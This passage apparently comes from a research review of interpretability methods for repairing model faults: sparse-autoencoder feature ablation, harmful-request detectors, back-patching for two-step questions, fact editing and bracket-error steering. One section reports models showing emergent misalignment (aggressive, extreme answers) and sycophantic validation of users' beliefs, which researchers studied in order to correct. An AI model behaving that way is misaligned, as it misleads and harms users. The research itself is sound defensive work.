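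| 55 features, chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT matched the classifier trained on balanced data overall and fell about three points short on the worst group. Gender still predicted every label in the training data, so the classifier could have gone back to relying on it if the ablation had left enough information in the activations. Instead, gender accuracy fell slightly further, which suggests that little usable gender information remained.

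A simpler method that also needs no balanced labels did fairly well, reaching 83.3%. It trained a classifier only on the similarity between the biography and each of 20 words chosen for their relation to the two jobs, such as "hospital" and "tenure".

The comparison with neurons is weaker than it looks. Marks and colleagues gave up on a neuron version of SHIFT because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. For the neuron row in the table, they instead used the gender labels of the balanced set to pick the 55 neurons that matter most for gender, which they describe as an unfair advantage. However, 55 neurons may be too few. In a separate test on verb agreement, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. That test also favours features, since one error term can carry as much information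 as a whole activation. "Neuron" here means any single number in these outputs, including the residual stream, and the neurons inside an MLP block might be easier to work with. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) disputes, as its title indicates, that compact circuits require features.

The March 2024 version of the paper has no control that removes 55 random features. Such a control would be easy to beat if the features came from the whole collection, because a typical token activates only 54 to 108 of the roughly 33,000 features in a layer's residual stream, so most of the 55 would be inactive. A harder control would remove 55 of the 67 influential features at random. On average, that would remove about ten of the twelve features that the researchers chose to keep, which would test whether their judgement mattered.

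### What the human judge contributes

Most methods for removing a misleading cue need labelled examples for which relying on the cue would give the wrong answer, such as male nurses. A developer may have none if, for instance, all the X-rays of sick patients come from one hospital and all those of healthy patients from another. With SHIFT, the developer only has to recognise which features represent the hospital, and doesn't need to find sick patients at the second hospital.

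This depends heavily on the person doing the recognising. In the row for features chosen using gender labels, labels from the balanced set replace that person's judgement. Overall accuracy is the same, but accuracy for the worst group is 62.9%, against 76.0% with the human choices. So the human choices were at least as good as the label-based ones. But the judges in this experiment had designed the dataset and knew that the unwanted cue was gender. Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove cues that nobody has identified in advance. That would be its most valuable use, but this experiment doesn't really test it.

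Gender is also an easy cue to spot, since many of the influential features detected gendered pronouns and names. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, an online critique, deleted the gender-related tokens from the biased training data and trained a classifier directly on the embeddings, using a different language model. The classifier reached 92.7% accuracy on balanced data, compared with 89% for one trained on the balanced data itself, though another random seed could reverse the order.

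So a list of words can do this particular job without an autoencoder. SHIFT did work, in that removing the features removed the dependence on gender, which wasn't guaranteed. But the experiment isn't good evidence that the job requires features. A better test would use a cue that doesn't depend on individual words, such as writing style, and judges who don't know what to look for.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

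*Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports a more demanding comparison. The researchers trained detectors to recognise harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized chat model. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The researchers then tested the detectors on other datasets and on jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training.

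An ordinary linear classifier on the raw activations scored above 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. A detector with about 20 features could fit the training examples but did noticeably worse on the new prompts, and a detector with a single feature couldn't even fit the training examples. The researchers had expected detectors with only a few features to do better on the new prompts, because they would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training set.

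This doesn't bear directly on SHIFT, since Smith and colleagues had labels for what they wanted to detect and weren't trying to find an unknown cue. Another of their measurements is more worrying for SHIFT. A linear classifier trained on the autoencoder's full reconstruction (everything except the error term) scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the raw activations. The error term therefore held information about harmful intent. In another model it could hold part of a misleading cue, and nobody inspecting the features would see it.

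The features did help with debugging the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions, while all the harmful prompts were instructions. The researchers removed such differences from the data before training the detectors, which also helped the linear classifier. This is probably the most convincing use of features for repair in their report, though they repaired the dataset rather than the network.

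Even here, a simpler method may be enough. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) detected misleading correlations about as well without autoencoders as with them. According to Smith and colleagues, one simpler method was to read the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary linear classifier. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes a pattern in which autoencoders looked promising, but their advantage disappeared once the researchers worked hard on the alternative. The gendered-word result fits that pattern well.

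Google DeepMind's team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but it still found some uses promising. One was exploratory debugging of unexplained failures, for which it cited Marks and colleagues' work as an example.

### SHIFT as a benchmark

SHIFT had meanwhile become a way to grade autoencoders. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with a language model and scored each autoencoder by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

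score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy with ideal training − original accuracy)

For the profession column above, SHIFT without retraining scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, and the neuron version scores 0.44.

The automated judge agreed only moderately with human labels, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It tended to miss features that were related to the concept. Karvonen and colleagues also tried a version without the judge, which trains a second classifier to predict gender and ablates the features that classifier depends on most. Scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.81, and the version without it is much faster. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used suite of tests, adopted the faster version under the name Spurious Correlation Removal. This version makes sense for a benchmark,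 but it needs gender labels, and SHIFT was attractive as a debugging method mainly because it didn't need labels for the cue.

Chanin (2026) later audited the benchmark in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found it unreliable. Chanin generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features, which made it possible to build an autoencoder with perfect features. At the standard setting, which ablates ten features, this perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test ablated 500 features, better autoencoders tended to get worse scores (a rank correlation of −0.64). On a real language model, the score at the standard setting fell during training for two of four autoencoders, whereas Karvonen and colleagues had found that it generally rose. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the benchmark.

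Perhaps a perfect autoencoder does badly because it keeps the unwanted cue in a single feature, so a test that always removes ten features also removes nine that the classifier could have used. A person running SHIFT can stop after one, so the audit is a problem for the benchmark more than for the repair. But it also means that good benchmark scores on other models and datasets can't make up for the original demonstration covering only one classifier.

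### Comparing good and bad completions

A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of classes, so a developer needs another way to define the failure. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI gave a faulty model the same prompt repeatedly until it had produced both a bad answer and an acceptable one, then looked for the features that favoured the bad answer.

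For one answer and one token of the prompt, a feature's attribution is

attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation at that token in a middle layer, ā is its average over many prompts, d is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient of the model's loss on the answer. The loss is lower when the model assigns the answer a higher probability. A positive attribution means the feature was more active than usual and made this answer more likely.

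Suppose a feature is 3 above its average, and g · d is −0.2 for the bad answer and 0.1 for the good one. The attributions are 0.6 and −0.3, so the difference is 0.9 and the feature ranks high. A feature that only detects a medical question might make both answers more likely, with an attribution of 0.6 for each. Its difference is zero, so it is excluded. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged these differences over the tokens of the prompt and over all the pairs, and kept the 100 features with the largest averages. The calculation takes little enough compute to run on the autoencoders they typically use, which have about 2 million features.

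Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations are identical and only the gradients differ. The method can therefore find features that are active on the prompt, but it will miss any that become active only after the model starts generating a bad answer.

They tried it on two faults. Training one model to give inaccurate health information had made it misbehave on unrelated topics too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They collected 35 pairs of answers from this model, and many of the top features had directions close to those of words such as "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "immoral". They collected another 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

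The researchers tested the features by steering the models, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. GPT-5 graded the answers. Subtracting many of the top features made the faulty models behave better, and adding them made separate, well-behaved models behave worse. The plots show the typical range of effects for random features as a control. The researchers also compared the 100 features with another 100, chosen because their activations differed most between the faulty model and a well-behaved one. Fewer of those features could steer the behaviour, and their average effect was smaller, as one would expect if some were active without influencing the answer. Attribution is also more practical because the search needs only the faulty model.

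The same feature increased both faults the most, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The 53% is presumably in percentage points, since the model had shown no misaligned behaviour before steering. Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature because it was most active on heated political argument and adding it produced aggressive and extreme answers.

Both numbers measure how much worse a good model became. They show that the feature can produce the behaviour, but someone repairing the faulty model needs to know how much of the behaviour disappears when the feature is removed. The researchers show those results only in plots. They also didn't report how steering affected the models' other abilities. Subtracting a feature that responds to political argument could easily make a model worse at writing about politics, much as removing the water component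 made the boat detector miss the boat in fog.

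## Two-step questions in which the first answer arrives too late

The repairs in the previous sections mostly weakened or corrected components that pushed a network towards a wrong answer. A language model can also fail when it has the components it needs but they run in the wrong order. It may complete "The performer of Imagine is" with "John Lennon" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with "Yoko Ono", but still get "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" wrong.

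Researchers call this a two-hop question. John Lennon is the bridge entity, the answer to the first step that the model needs for the second. The prompt doesn't mention him, and a model that answers immediately doesn't write his name, so any sign that it used this intermediate answer has to be in its activations. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) searched activations for bridge entities and concluded that many of these failures happen because the model identifies the bridge entity too late.

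### Choosing questions that need both steps

The researchers built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six open models: LLaMA 2 7B and 13B, LLaMA 3 8B and 70B, and Pythia 6.9B and 12B. The "B" stands for billion parameters.

A model can sometimes get such a question right without taking two steps. To exclude these cases, the researchers gave each model two shortened prompts, "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model answered "Yoko Ono" to either, they dropped the question for that model. This left between 70,000 and 74,000 questions per model.

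This filter probably misses some shortcuts. "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" often appear together in text, and the association could be too weak to produce the answer from a shortened prompt but strong enough to help with the full one. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, uses a stricter filter that excludes any question whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

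Of the questions a model failed, Biran and colleagues kept only those for which it answered both steps correctly when asked about each one separately. This left 202 to 595 failures per model, which missing knowledge can't explain.

### Finding the bridge entity

To see what an activation contains, the researchers used Patchscopes, a form of activation patching that turns activations into text. They saved the residual stream at one token after one layer. They then ran the model on a second prompt, which gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with the placeholder "x", and replaced the activation at "x" with the saved one. They tried this at every layer in the second run and sampled three continuations each time. If any continuation described John Lennon, the bridge entity, they counted the saved activation as containing that entity.

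At the token "Imagine", they could decode the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of the questions, usually from an early layer. The final answer appeared at the last token of the prompt, "is", generally in later layers. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 8 and the answer around layer 17.

The researchers tested whether the bridge entity passed from "Imagine" to the last token by stopping the last token from attending to "Imagine" in seven neighbouring layers at a time and checking whether the output changed. They also looked for the bridge entity in the last token's activations and in what each layer added to them. At least one of these checks detected information reaching the last token in 71% to 97% of the questions, mostly in the middle layers.

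So the model seems to work out the performer in its early layers, pass the result to the last token and look up his spouse in its later layers. This can fail because different layers hold different knowledge. Suppose a model has 12 layers, and only layers 3 to 6 can turn a person's name into the name of their spouse. If "John Lennon" reaches the last token by layer 4, layers 5 and 6 can still look up Yoko Ono, but if it arrives at layer 8, the layers that could have done so have already run.

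LLaMA 3 8B fits this account well. When it answered correctly, the bridge entity appeared at layer 8.9 on average, and the first sign of information reaching the last token came at layer 10.2. When it failed, the bridge entity appeared later, at layer 11.9, but the first sign of transfer came earlier, at layer 7.5. The last token may have taken its information before the bridge entity appeared. However, the test for failed questions was looser, since any change in the output counted, which could explain some of the earlier transfer.

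The timing account fits longer questions less well. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps. For four-step questions that LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer first appeared at the last token around layer 4, before the first bridge entity appeared at the subject around layer 6. They suggest that the early layers recall many related facts at once, including likely answers, and that later attention layers select among them. They found no such reversal in two-step questions, so the timing account could be right for those but a poor guide to longer ones.

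### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues tested their diagnosis by running part of the computation again. Their method, back-patching, is activation patching with the same question in both runs. The experimenter copies a token's activation from a late layer in the first run to an earlier layer in the second. In the 12-layer example, copying the activation from layer 8 into layer 2 lets layers 3 to 6 process "John Lennon". The method doesn't change any weights, and the experimenter doesn't need to know the bridge entity.

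The table shows the average layer at which the bridge entity first appeared and the share of failures in which at least one back-patch produced the right answer.

| Model | Bridge layer, correct answers | Bridge layer, failures | Fixed at "Imagine" | Fixed at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
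| LLaMA 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

In two of the six models, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures. One of them, Pythia 6.9B, also has the highest share of fixed failures. A late bridge entity therefore can't be the whole explanation, even though rerunning the layers often helps.

The shares are upper limits because the researchers tried every pair of layers and counted a failure as fixed if any pair worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs in which the first layer comes after the second. If each had just a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, independently of the others, 39% of the failures would look fixed. Luck probably explains less than that, because real attempts on the same question aren't independent. Trying the same number of random disturbances would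 still be a useful control. Recognising which pair worked also requires the correct answer, which a user asking a real question doesn't have.

Back-patching helps much less when it uses one pair of layers chosen in advance. *Racing Thoughts* (2024) applied it to a different problem, words with several meanings, and gained more than 30% by searching for the best pair for each question. No single pair used for every question came close to that gain, and copying late activations into the earliest layers often made the model worse.

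In *Auto-Patching*, Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025) always copied hidden states from layer 15 to layer 8 of LLaMA 2 7B, and trained a classifier to choose the tokens. Accuracy on 1,024 two-step questions rose from 18.45% to 23.63%, a net correction of about 6% of the failures. Biran and colleagues corrected 42% by searching in the same model. The comparison is a bit unfair to *Auto-Patching*, which didn't exclude questions for which the model lacked one of the facts. On the other hand, its test seems to reuse the questions that supplied the classifier's training data. The classifier selected nearly every token, so it added little to the fixed rule.

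*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) repeated back-patching up to ten times in a row in models that process images and text. Accuracy fell after the first round in all but one combination of model and task, perhaps because the activations became less and less like those the layers had received in training.

### Adding a route back to the early layers

In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) only partly agree with the timing diagnosis. They studied prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the right answer is Leopold and the bridge entity is Maria. On 568 questions about people, LLaMA 2 7B chose the right answer 52.3% of the time and the bridge entity 42.4%.

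They traced this error to the word "mother". A token can't receive information from later tokens, so the activations at "mother" are the same as in "Mozart's mother is", and in the last few layers they strongly favour "Maria". After the last token picks up this information at around layer 28, the remaining layers raise the score for "Leopold", but they raise the score for "Maria" more. So the late layers can look up the second fact to some extent, but too weakly for "Leopold" to outscore the bridge entity, "Maria".

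Their remedy, back attention, makes back-patching a permanent, trainable part of the model. After a normal run, a new attention block at layer 6 collects information from all the higher layers, at every token the model could normally attend to. The model adds the result to the input of layer 6 and runs again from there. The block learns during training which layers and tokens to use, so nobody has to search for a pair. In the Mozart example, it learned to bring the activations of "mother" from layers 27 to 30 back to the last token.

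On Biran and colleagues' questions, accuracy rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in LLaMA 3 8B and from 8.8% to 40.1% in Mistral 7B. But the new block was trained on the task and the original models weren't, so ordinary fine-tuning might have produced some of the improvement. A fairer comparison would train an equally large block that doesn't receive information from higher layers.

Yu and colleagues' arithmetic experiments give better evidence for the mechanism. They trained small transformers from scratch to add two-digit numbers. Accuracy was 83.8% with one layer, 92.5% with two layers, and 93.8% with one layer plus back attention. In a separate test on LLaMA 7B, adding back attention at layer 6 worked best, and the gain shrank steadily at higher layers, as expected if the model needs enough remaining layers to finish the calculation.

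### Training an edited fact in both roles

The same problem affects developers who want to update a fact. Suppose they edit a model to change the citizenship of the baseball player Eddie Mathews from the United States to the United Kingdom. The edited model outputs the new country when asked directly, but it may still output Washington, D.C. when asked for the capital of his country of citizenship.

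In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to which layers each editing method changes. ROME and MEMIT change MLP weights in early layers. If the edited fact is the second step, the entity it is about may not appear until after those layers, so the edit has no effect. WISE changes a late layer, by which time the model may have already taken the first step using the old fact. In LLaMA 3 8B, ROME scored higher when the edited fact came first (16.7%) than when it came second (7.8%), while WISE scored lower when it came first (49.9%) than when it came second (67.4%).

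They also split the failures of unedited models into two kinds. For some questions, the bridge entity reached the last token but the model still answered incorrectly, and back-patching worked better. For others, the bridge entity rarely reached the last token, and copying the activation there directly from the end of the first step worked better.

CaKE uses this diagnosis to write training data. To teach the model that a person is now a citizen of Japan, CaKE starts with plain statements of the fact. It then adds questions that use the fact in the second step, for example by giving three people differently coloured clothes and asking for the citizenship of the one in green. Other questions use the fact in the first step, so a prompt might say that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and ask which page covers the person's country. The clothes and page numbers are arbitrary,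 so the training doesn't reveal answers to the later test.

CaKE fine-tunes the model on these examples with LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. It adds these matrices to the MLP blocks in every layer, so it doesn't depend on the disputed claim that locating a fact shows where to edit it.

Yao and colleagues tested it on MQuAKE, a benchmark that edits facts and then asks questions of two to four steps that depend on them. These are the results for LLaMA 3 8B:

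| Method | Single steps, invented changes | Full questions, invented changes | Full questions, real changes over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (early layer) | 86.8% | 17.6% | 8.4% |
| MEMIT (early layers) | 76.3% | 11.5% | 3.7% |
| WISE (late layer) | 38.2% | 24.0% | 62.9% |
| IFMET (early and late layers) | 81.9% | 23.2% | 46.1% |
| LoRA on the plain facts | 66.0% | 27.6% | 66.0% |
| CaKE | 90.6% | 57.3% | 81.4% |

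Ordinary LoRA is the most informative baseline because CaKE uses the same kind of training with different data. CaKE scored roughly twice as high as LoRA on the invented changes. The advantage was smaller in LLaMA 3 70B, where LoRA reached 53.2% and CaKE 65.4%. CaKE barely changed LLaMA 3 8B's general abilities, with a loss of at most one percentage point on any of four standard benchmarks.

But CaKE's data also contains more varied questions, and variety alone could help a model learn a fact. To test whether the fact's role in the questions matters, a developer could train one model on questions that use the fact in the first step, another on questions that use it in the second, and a third on an equal mixture, with the same number of questions for each model.

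### Writing down the intermediate step

A model can avoid the timing problem by writing "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" before it answers, which is called chain of thought. Once the name is in the text, the model processes it from the first layer onwards, so the second step becomes a one-step question.

Biran and colleagues expected writing out the steps to be far more effective than back-patching for anyone who only wants correct answers. In Jan and colleagues' test, it reached 27.44%, compared with 23.63% for their patching method. Written steps could also make simple edits more useful. If a model edited with ROME got each written step right 86.8% of the time, and the steps were independent, it would correctly answer about 75% of two-step questions and 57% of four-step ones. By this rough calculation, the four-step figure would match CaKE's 57.3% without written steps.

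However, the model has to follow the procedure. MeLLo, another method that Yao and colleagues compared, keeps the new facts in a separate list and prompts the model to split each question into smaller written ones. It answered only 16.1% of the questions about invented changes, and Yao and colleagues observed that the model often failed to follow the intended pattern.

Writing out steps also takes time and computation, so researchers are still looking for alternatives. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports a more efficient method, Thinking States, with accuracy close to that of chain of thought on two-step questions. It beat other methods without chain of thought by more than 20% when the fine-tuning data contained the necessary facts, and by 7% in a second version of the test.

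### Facts learned only in isolation

Newer experiments suggest that how a model learns a fact matters, as well as the layer where the bridge entity appears. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including LLaMA 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so they could not have memorised the answers. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one was real.

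*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible reason, based on an 8-layer transformer trained on 40,000 artificial facts. The model saw 95% of the facts both alone and in two-step questions, and the other 5% only alone. It eventually learned to use a fact from the 5% as the first step of a new question, but never as the second step, however long the training lasted.

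The reason seems to be that, for a single fact, the lower layers already produce the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output, so the upper layers aren't trained to look up that fact from a bridge entity. Zhang and colleagues checked this by using a linear formula to predict the final activations from those at layer 5, which worked almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-step questions. This would also explain why CaKE's data helps, since it trains the model to use the edited fact as a second step.

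They then made the upper four layers use the same weights as the lower four, so the model ran the same layers twice. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was an isolated one, and to 84% when both facts were. On natural-language questions based on Wikidata, accuracy was 79% and 66%, respectively.

This kind of looped model did much worse in Zhang and Chen's *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026), answering almost none of the questions. The bridge entities in those questions appeared in no two-step training example, which probably made the test harder than the earlier experiment. The isolated facts in that experiment were a random 5%, so most of their entities would still have served as bridges in other training questions.

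Zhang and Chen then had the model convert the bridge entity into a token embedding before the second loop, which is like writing the name down internally. Two of their three versions answered almost every question correctly when trained to predict only the final answers. But language models are normally trained to predict every token of a text, and with that training, accuracy rose and then declined. The decline came from the second step, although the model could still recall both facts.

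Putting the facts in the prompt doesn't solve the problem either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave newly trained models seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and a question. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right about 50% of the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text. Much larger models may do better, but models of this size couldn't reliably answer even the simplest two-step questions.

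## Bracket errors caused by competing components

Bracket errors in code seem to occur because components promote different answers at the same time, whereas two-step questions can fail because the right components run too late. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) found that models that close the wrong number of brackets often contain components that promote the right number, but other components outweigh them.

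Syntax errors are now fairly rare in ordinary use. *CodeEval* (2026) puts their average rate in generated Python at 1.8%. But further training can bring bracket errors back. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), bracket errors made up 12% of a base model's few parsing failures and about 98% of two fine-tuned versions' failures, mostly because of extra closing brackets. The published counts imply that roughly half of the fine-tuned models' programs failed to parse.

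### One token, four levels of difficulty

Rai and colleagues' seven models were four sizes of GPT-2, Llama 2 7B, CodeLlama 7B (a version of Llama 2 trained further on code) and Pythia 6.9B. All are small and old by current standards. A typical prompt is

```
#print the string 454
print(str(str(454
```

and the right continuation is `)))`. These models have a separate token for each run of one, two, three or four closing brackets, so they have to choose the right token in a single step. A model that starts with `))` and leaves the rest for later hardly ever gets the total right.

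The prompts come in four levels, which need one to four brackets. Within a level, only the three-digit number changes. Every model scored at least 99% at one and two brackets. Three and four brackets were harder for most models, and larger models didn't always do better. At three brackets, GPT-2 Medium scored 93% and the much larger GPT-2 XL scored 0%.

### Reading a component's vote

A language model produces its logits by multiplying the final residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which holds one direction for each token. Multiplying a single component's output by the same matrix gives the amount it adds to each token's logit:

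vote for a token = component's output · token's direction

This is direct vocabulary projection, an application of the logit lens. Suppose a head outputs (2, 1), and the directions are (1, 1) for `)))` and (1, −1) for `))`. The head's score is 2 + 1 = 3 for `)))` and 2 − 1 = 1 for `))`. Rai and colleagues calculated these scores at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the bracket. Unlike patching, this method doesn't require a new run for every component.

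An attention head's output depends on the tokens it reads from, so its votes can differ a lot between prompts. A neuron in an MLP block is more limited. It adds one fixed vector multiplied by its activation, so its ranking of the tokens either stays the same or, when the activation is negative, reverses. (Activations can be negative in CodeLlama, unlike in a ReLU network.)

For example, neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama has `)` near the bottom of its ranking and `)))` and `))))` near the top. On one-bracket prompts its activation averages −1.04, which reverses the ranking and promotes `)`. On four-bracket prompts it averages 1.29, which promotes `))))` but also the wrong token `)))`. Since a neuron has only one ranking and its reverse, it can favour the right token at no more than two of the four levels.

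### Sound and faulty mechanisms

The researchers counted a vote as correct if the component scored the right token at least as high as the other three bracket tokens. They measured each component's accuracy on 350 training prompts per level. If a component reached 70% at more than one level, they said it implemented a sound mechanism. Faulty mechanisms are the less reliable ones, which may be right in narrow conditions but promote wrong tokens elsewhere.

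It makes sense to require accuracy at more than one level, because a head that promoted `))))` on every prompt would be 100% accurate at four brackets without keeping track of anything. Most of the components that did well did so at only one level, and some of them may be no better than such a head. In CodeLlama, 27 of the 1,024 heads reached 70% accuracy at one level, six at two levels and one at all four. Of the neurons, 852 reached it at one level, six at two and none at more.

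Head 0 in layer 30, the only head that succeeded everywhere, was right almost 100% of the time, while the full model averaged 96%. The other components therefore slightly lowered the model's accuracy. This head mostly attends to the first function name whose bracket is still open.

Even the good components rarely single out one token. In a second measurement, a component "promotes" a token if it gives that token at least half the highest score it gives any token. Recall is how often the component promotes a token when that token is right, and precision is how often the token is right when the component promotes it. If `))))` is right for half the prompts in a test set, a head that always promotes it has 100% recall but 50% precision. A few real components had high recall, but none had high precision. The components tend to raise the scores of several bracket tokens together, which Rai and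 colleagues call noisy promotion.

The table uses invented scores to show how this can produce an error. Head A's scores depend on the number of open brackets, while the scores from heads B and C are the same for every prompt. Each cell gives the score for `))` and then the score for `)))`.

| Component | Prompt that needs `))` | Prompt that needs `)))` |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and 1 | 1 and 3 |
| B | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
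| C | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Total | 8 and 3 (right) | 6 and 5 (wrong) |

B and C look helpful on the two-bracket prompt, but they outweigh A on the three-bracket prompt. Doubling A's output changes the three-bracket totals to 7 and 8, so the model answers that prompt correctly. It still answers the two-bracket prompt correctly, with totals of 11 and 4.

### Scaling up the reliable heads

RASteer, the repair method that Rai and colleagues built on this idea, ranks components by the number of levels at which they reach 70%. It breaks ties with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. While the model runs, RASteer multiplies the outputs of the top-ranked components by a factor between 1.1 and 2, which the researchers chose for each model using separate prompts. This doesn't change the model's weights.

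RASteer scales the same heads on every prompt and at every token, since in real use nobody would know in advance where a bracket is due or how many the code needs. These are the results at the two harder levels:

| Model | Three brackets, before | Four brackets, before | Four brackets, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | little change |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | about 100% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | about 100% |
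| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | about 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 1% | about 100% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98% | 87% | about 100% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 83% | about 100% |

At three brackets, every model reached about 100% accuracy. Sixty heads were enough for all the successful repairs, and some needed far fewer. In GPT-2 XL, scaling five heads raised accuracy at three brackets from 0% to 100%, while scaling 60 neurons had no effect.

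Accuracy at one and two brackets stayed close to perfect, so RASteer probably didn't just push every answer towards longer runs of brackets. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) describe a repair to a small Llama model that failed this kind of check. The model never recognised contradictions, and adding a vector to a late layer fixed this completely when they added it only on questions whose answer was "contradiction". On questions the model already handled well, the same vector lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model began to report contradictions that weren't there.

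To check for wider damage, Rai and colleagues scaled 20 heads in each of the three largest models and tested them on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. CodeLlama went from 30.48% to 29.87% (one problem fewer), Pythia from 10.36% to 10.97% (one more), and Llama 2 from 11.58% to 17.07% (nine more). Scaling up to 60 heads lowered the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia by 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

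There is no such check for the GPT-2 models, which can't solve any HumanEval problems to begin with. The researchers also didn't report whether bracket errors had caused Llama 2's earlier failures on the extra problems it solved.

They then tried RASteer on arithmetic with two numbers, ranking heads by recall and scaling the top 30.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
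| GPT-2 XL | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 17.50% → 17.50% | 19.66% → 23.66% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 25.41% → 31.66% | 0% → 2.50% | 14.41% → 34.66% | 19.91% → 34.75% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.33% → 84.33% | 87.91% → 88.00% | 74.08% → 80.08% | 78.16% → 79.91% |

Pythia improved the most but still got about two thirds of the multiplications wrong. GPT-2 XL stayed at zero on addition and subtraction, as one would expect if none of its heads reliably promoted the right answer, because scaling can only strengthen a correct signal that already exists.

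### Whether reliability carries over to other code

The test prompts differ from the training prompts only in the three-digit number, which has nothing to do with the brackets. Each level of the test therefore repeats nearly the same question 150 times, so a score near 100% is weak evidence that the method works on other code. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may have exaggerated the method's effectiveness.

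On these prompts, a head could be right every time by counting the word `str` instead of the open brackets. Prompts with other function names, or with some brackets already closed, would distinguish between the two rules. It's also unclear whether RASteer would help the fine-tuned models that added extra brackets. The models had presumably closed too few brackets in the four-bracket failures that RASteer corrected.

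A comparison of RASteer with a ranking based on activation patching gives better evidence that some heads are useful across levels. Activation patching needs prompts that the model gets right. GPT-2 XL got none right at three or four brackets, so its patching ranking came entirely from the one- and two-bracket prompts. Scaling the top heads from that ranking still improved accuracy at four brackets about as much as RASteer did.

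In the three smaller GPT-2 models, scaling the heads picked by patching didn't help at four brackets. But there were again no successful four-bracket prompts to use for patching, while RASteer ranked heads using all four levels, which gave RASteer an advantage in this comparison.

### Effects that pass through later layers

A component's direct vote doesn't include its effects through later layers, which also read its output. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, used a similar projection to study wrong plus and minus signs in mathematical working. In Gemma 3 27B, they found heads in layer 60 that had no direct vote but influenced the sign through later MLP blocks, so a ranking by direct votes would miss them. Switching off the heads that pushed towards the wrong sign reduced that sign's lead by an average of 0.80 logits on held-out calculus problems.

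A method that scales heads up may benefit from missing those at earlier tokens, where their outputs can affect the prediction only indirectly. In GPT-2 Medium, scaling ten heads chosen by RASteer gave an accuracy of about 100%. When Rai and colleagues also scaled five heads that patching had found at earlier tokens, accuracy fell to 4%, and with ten such heads it was close to zero.

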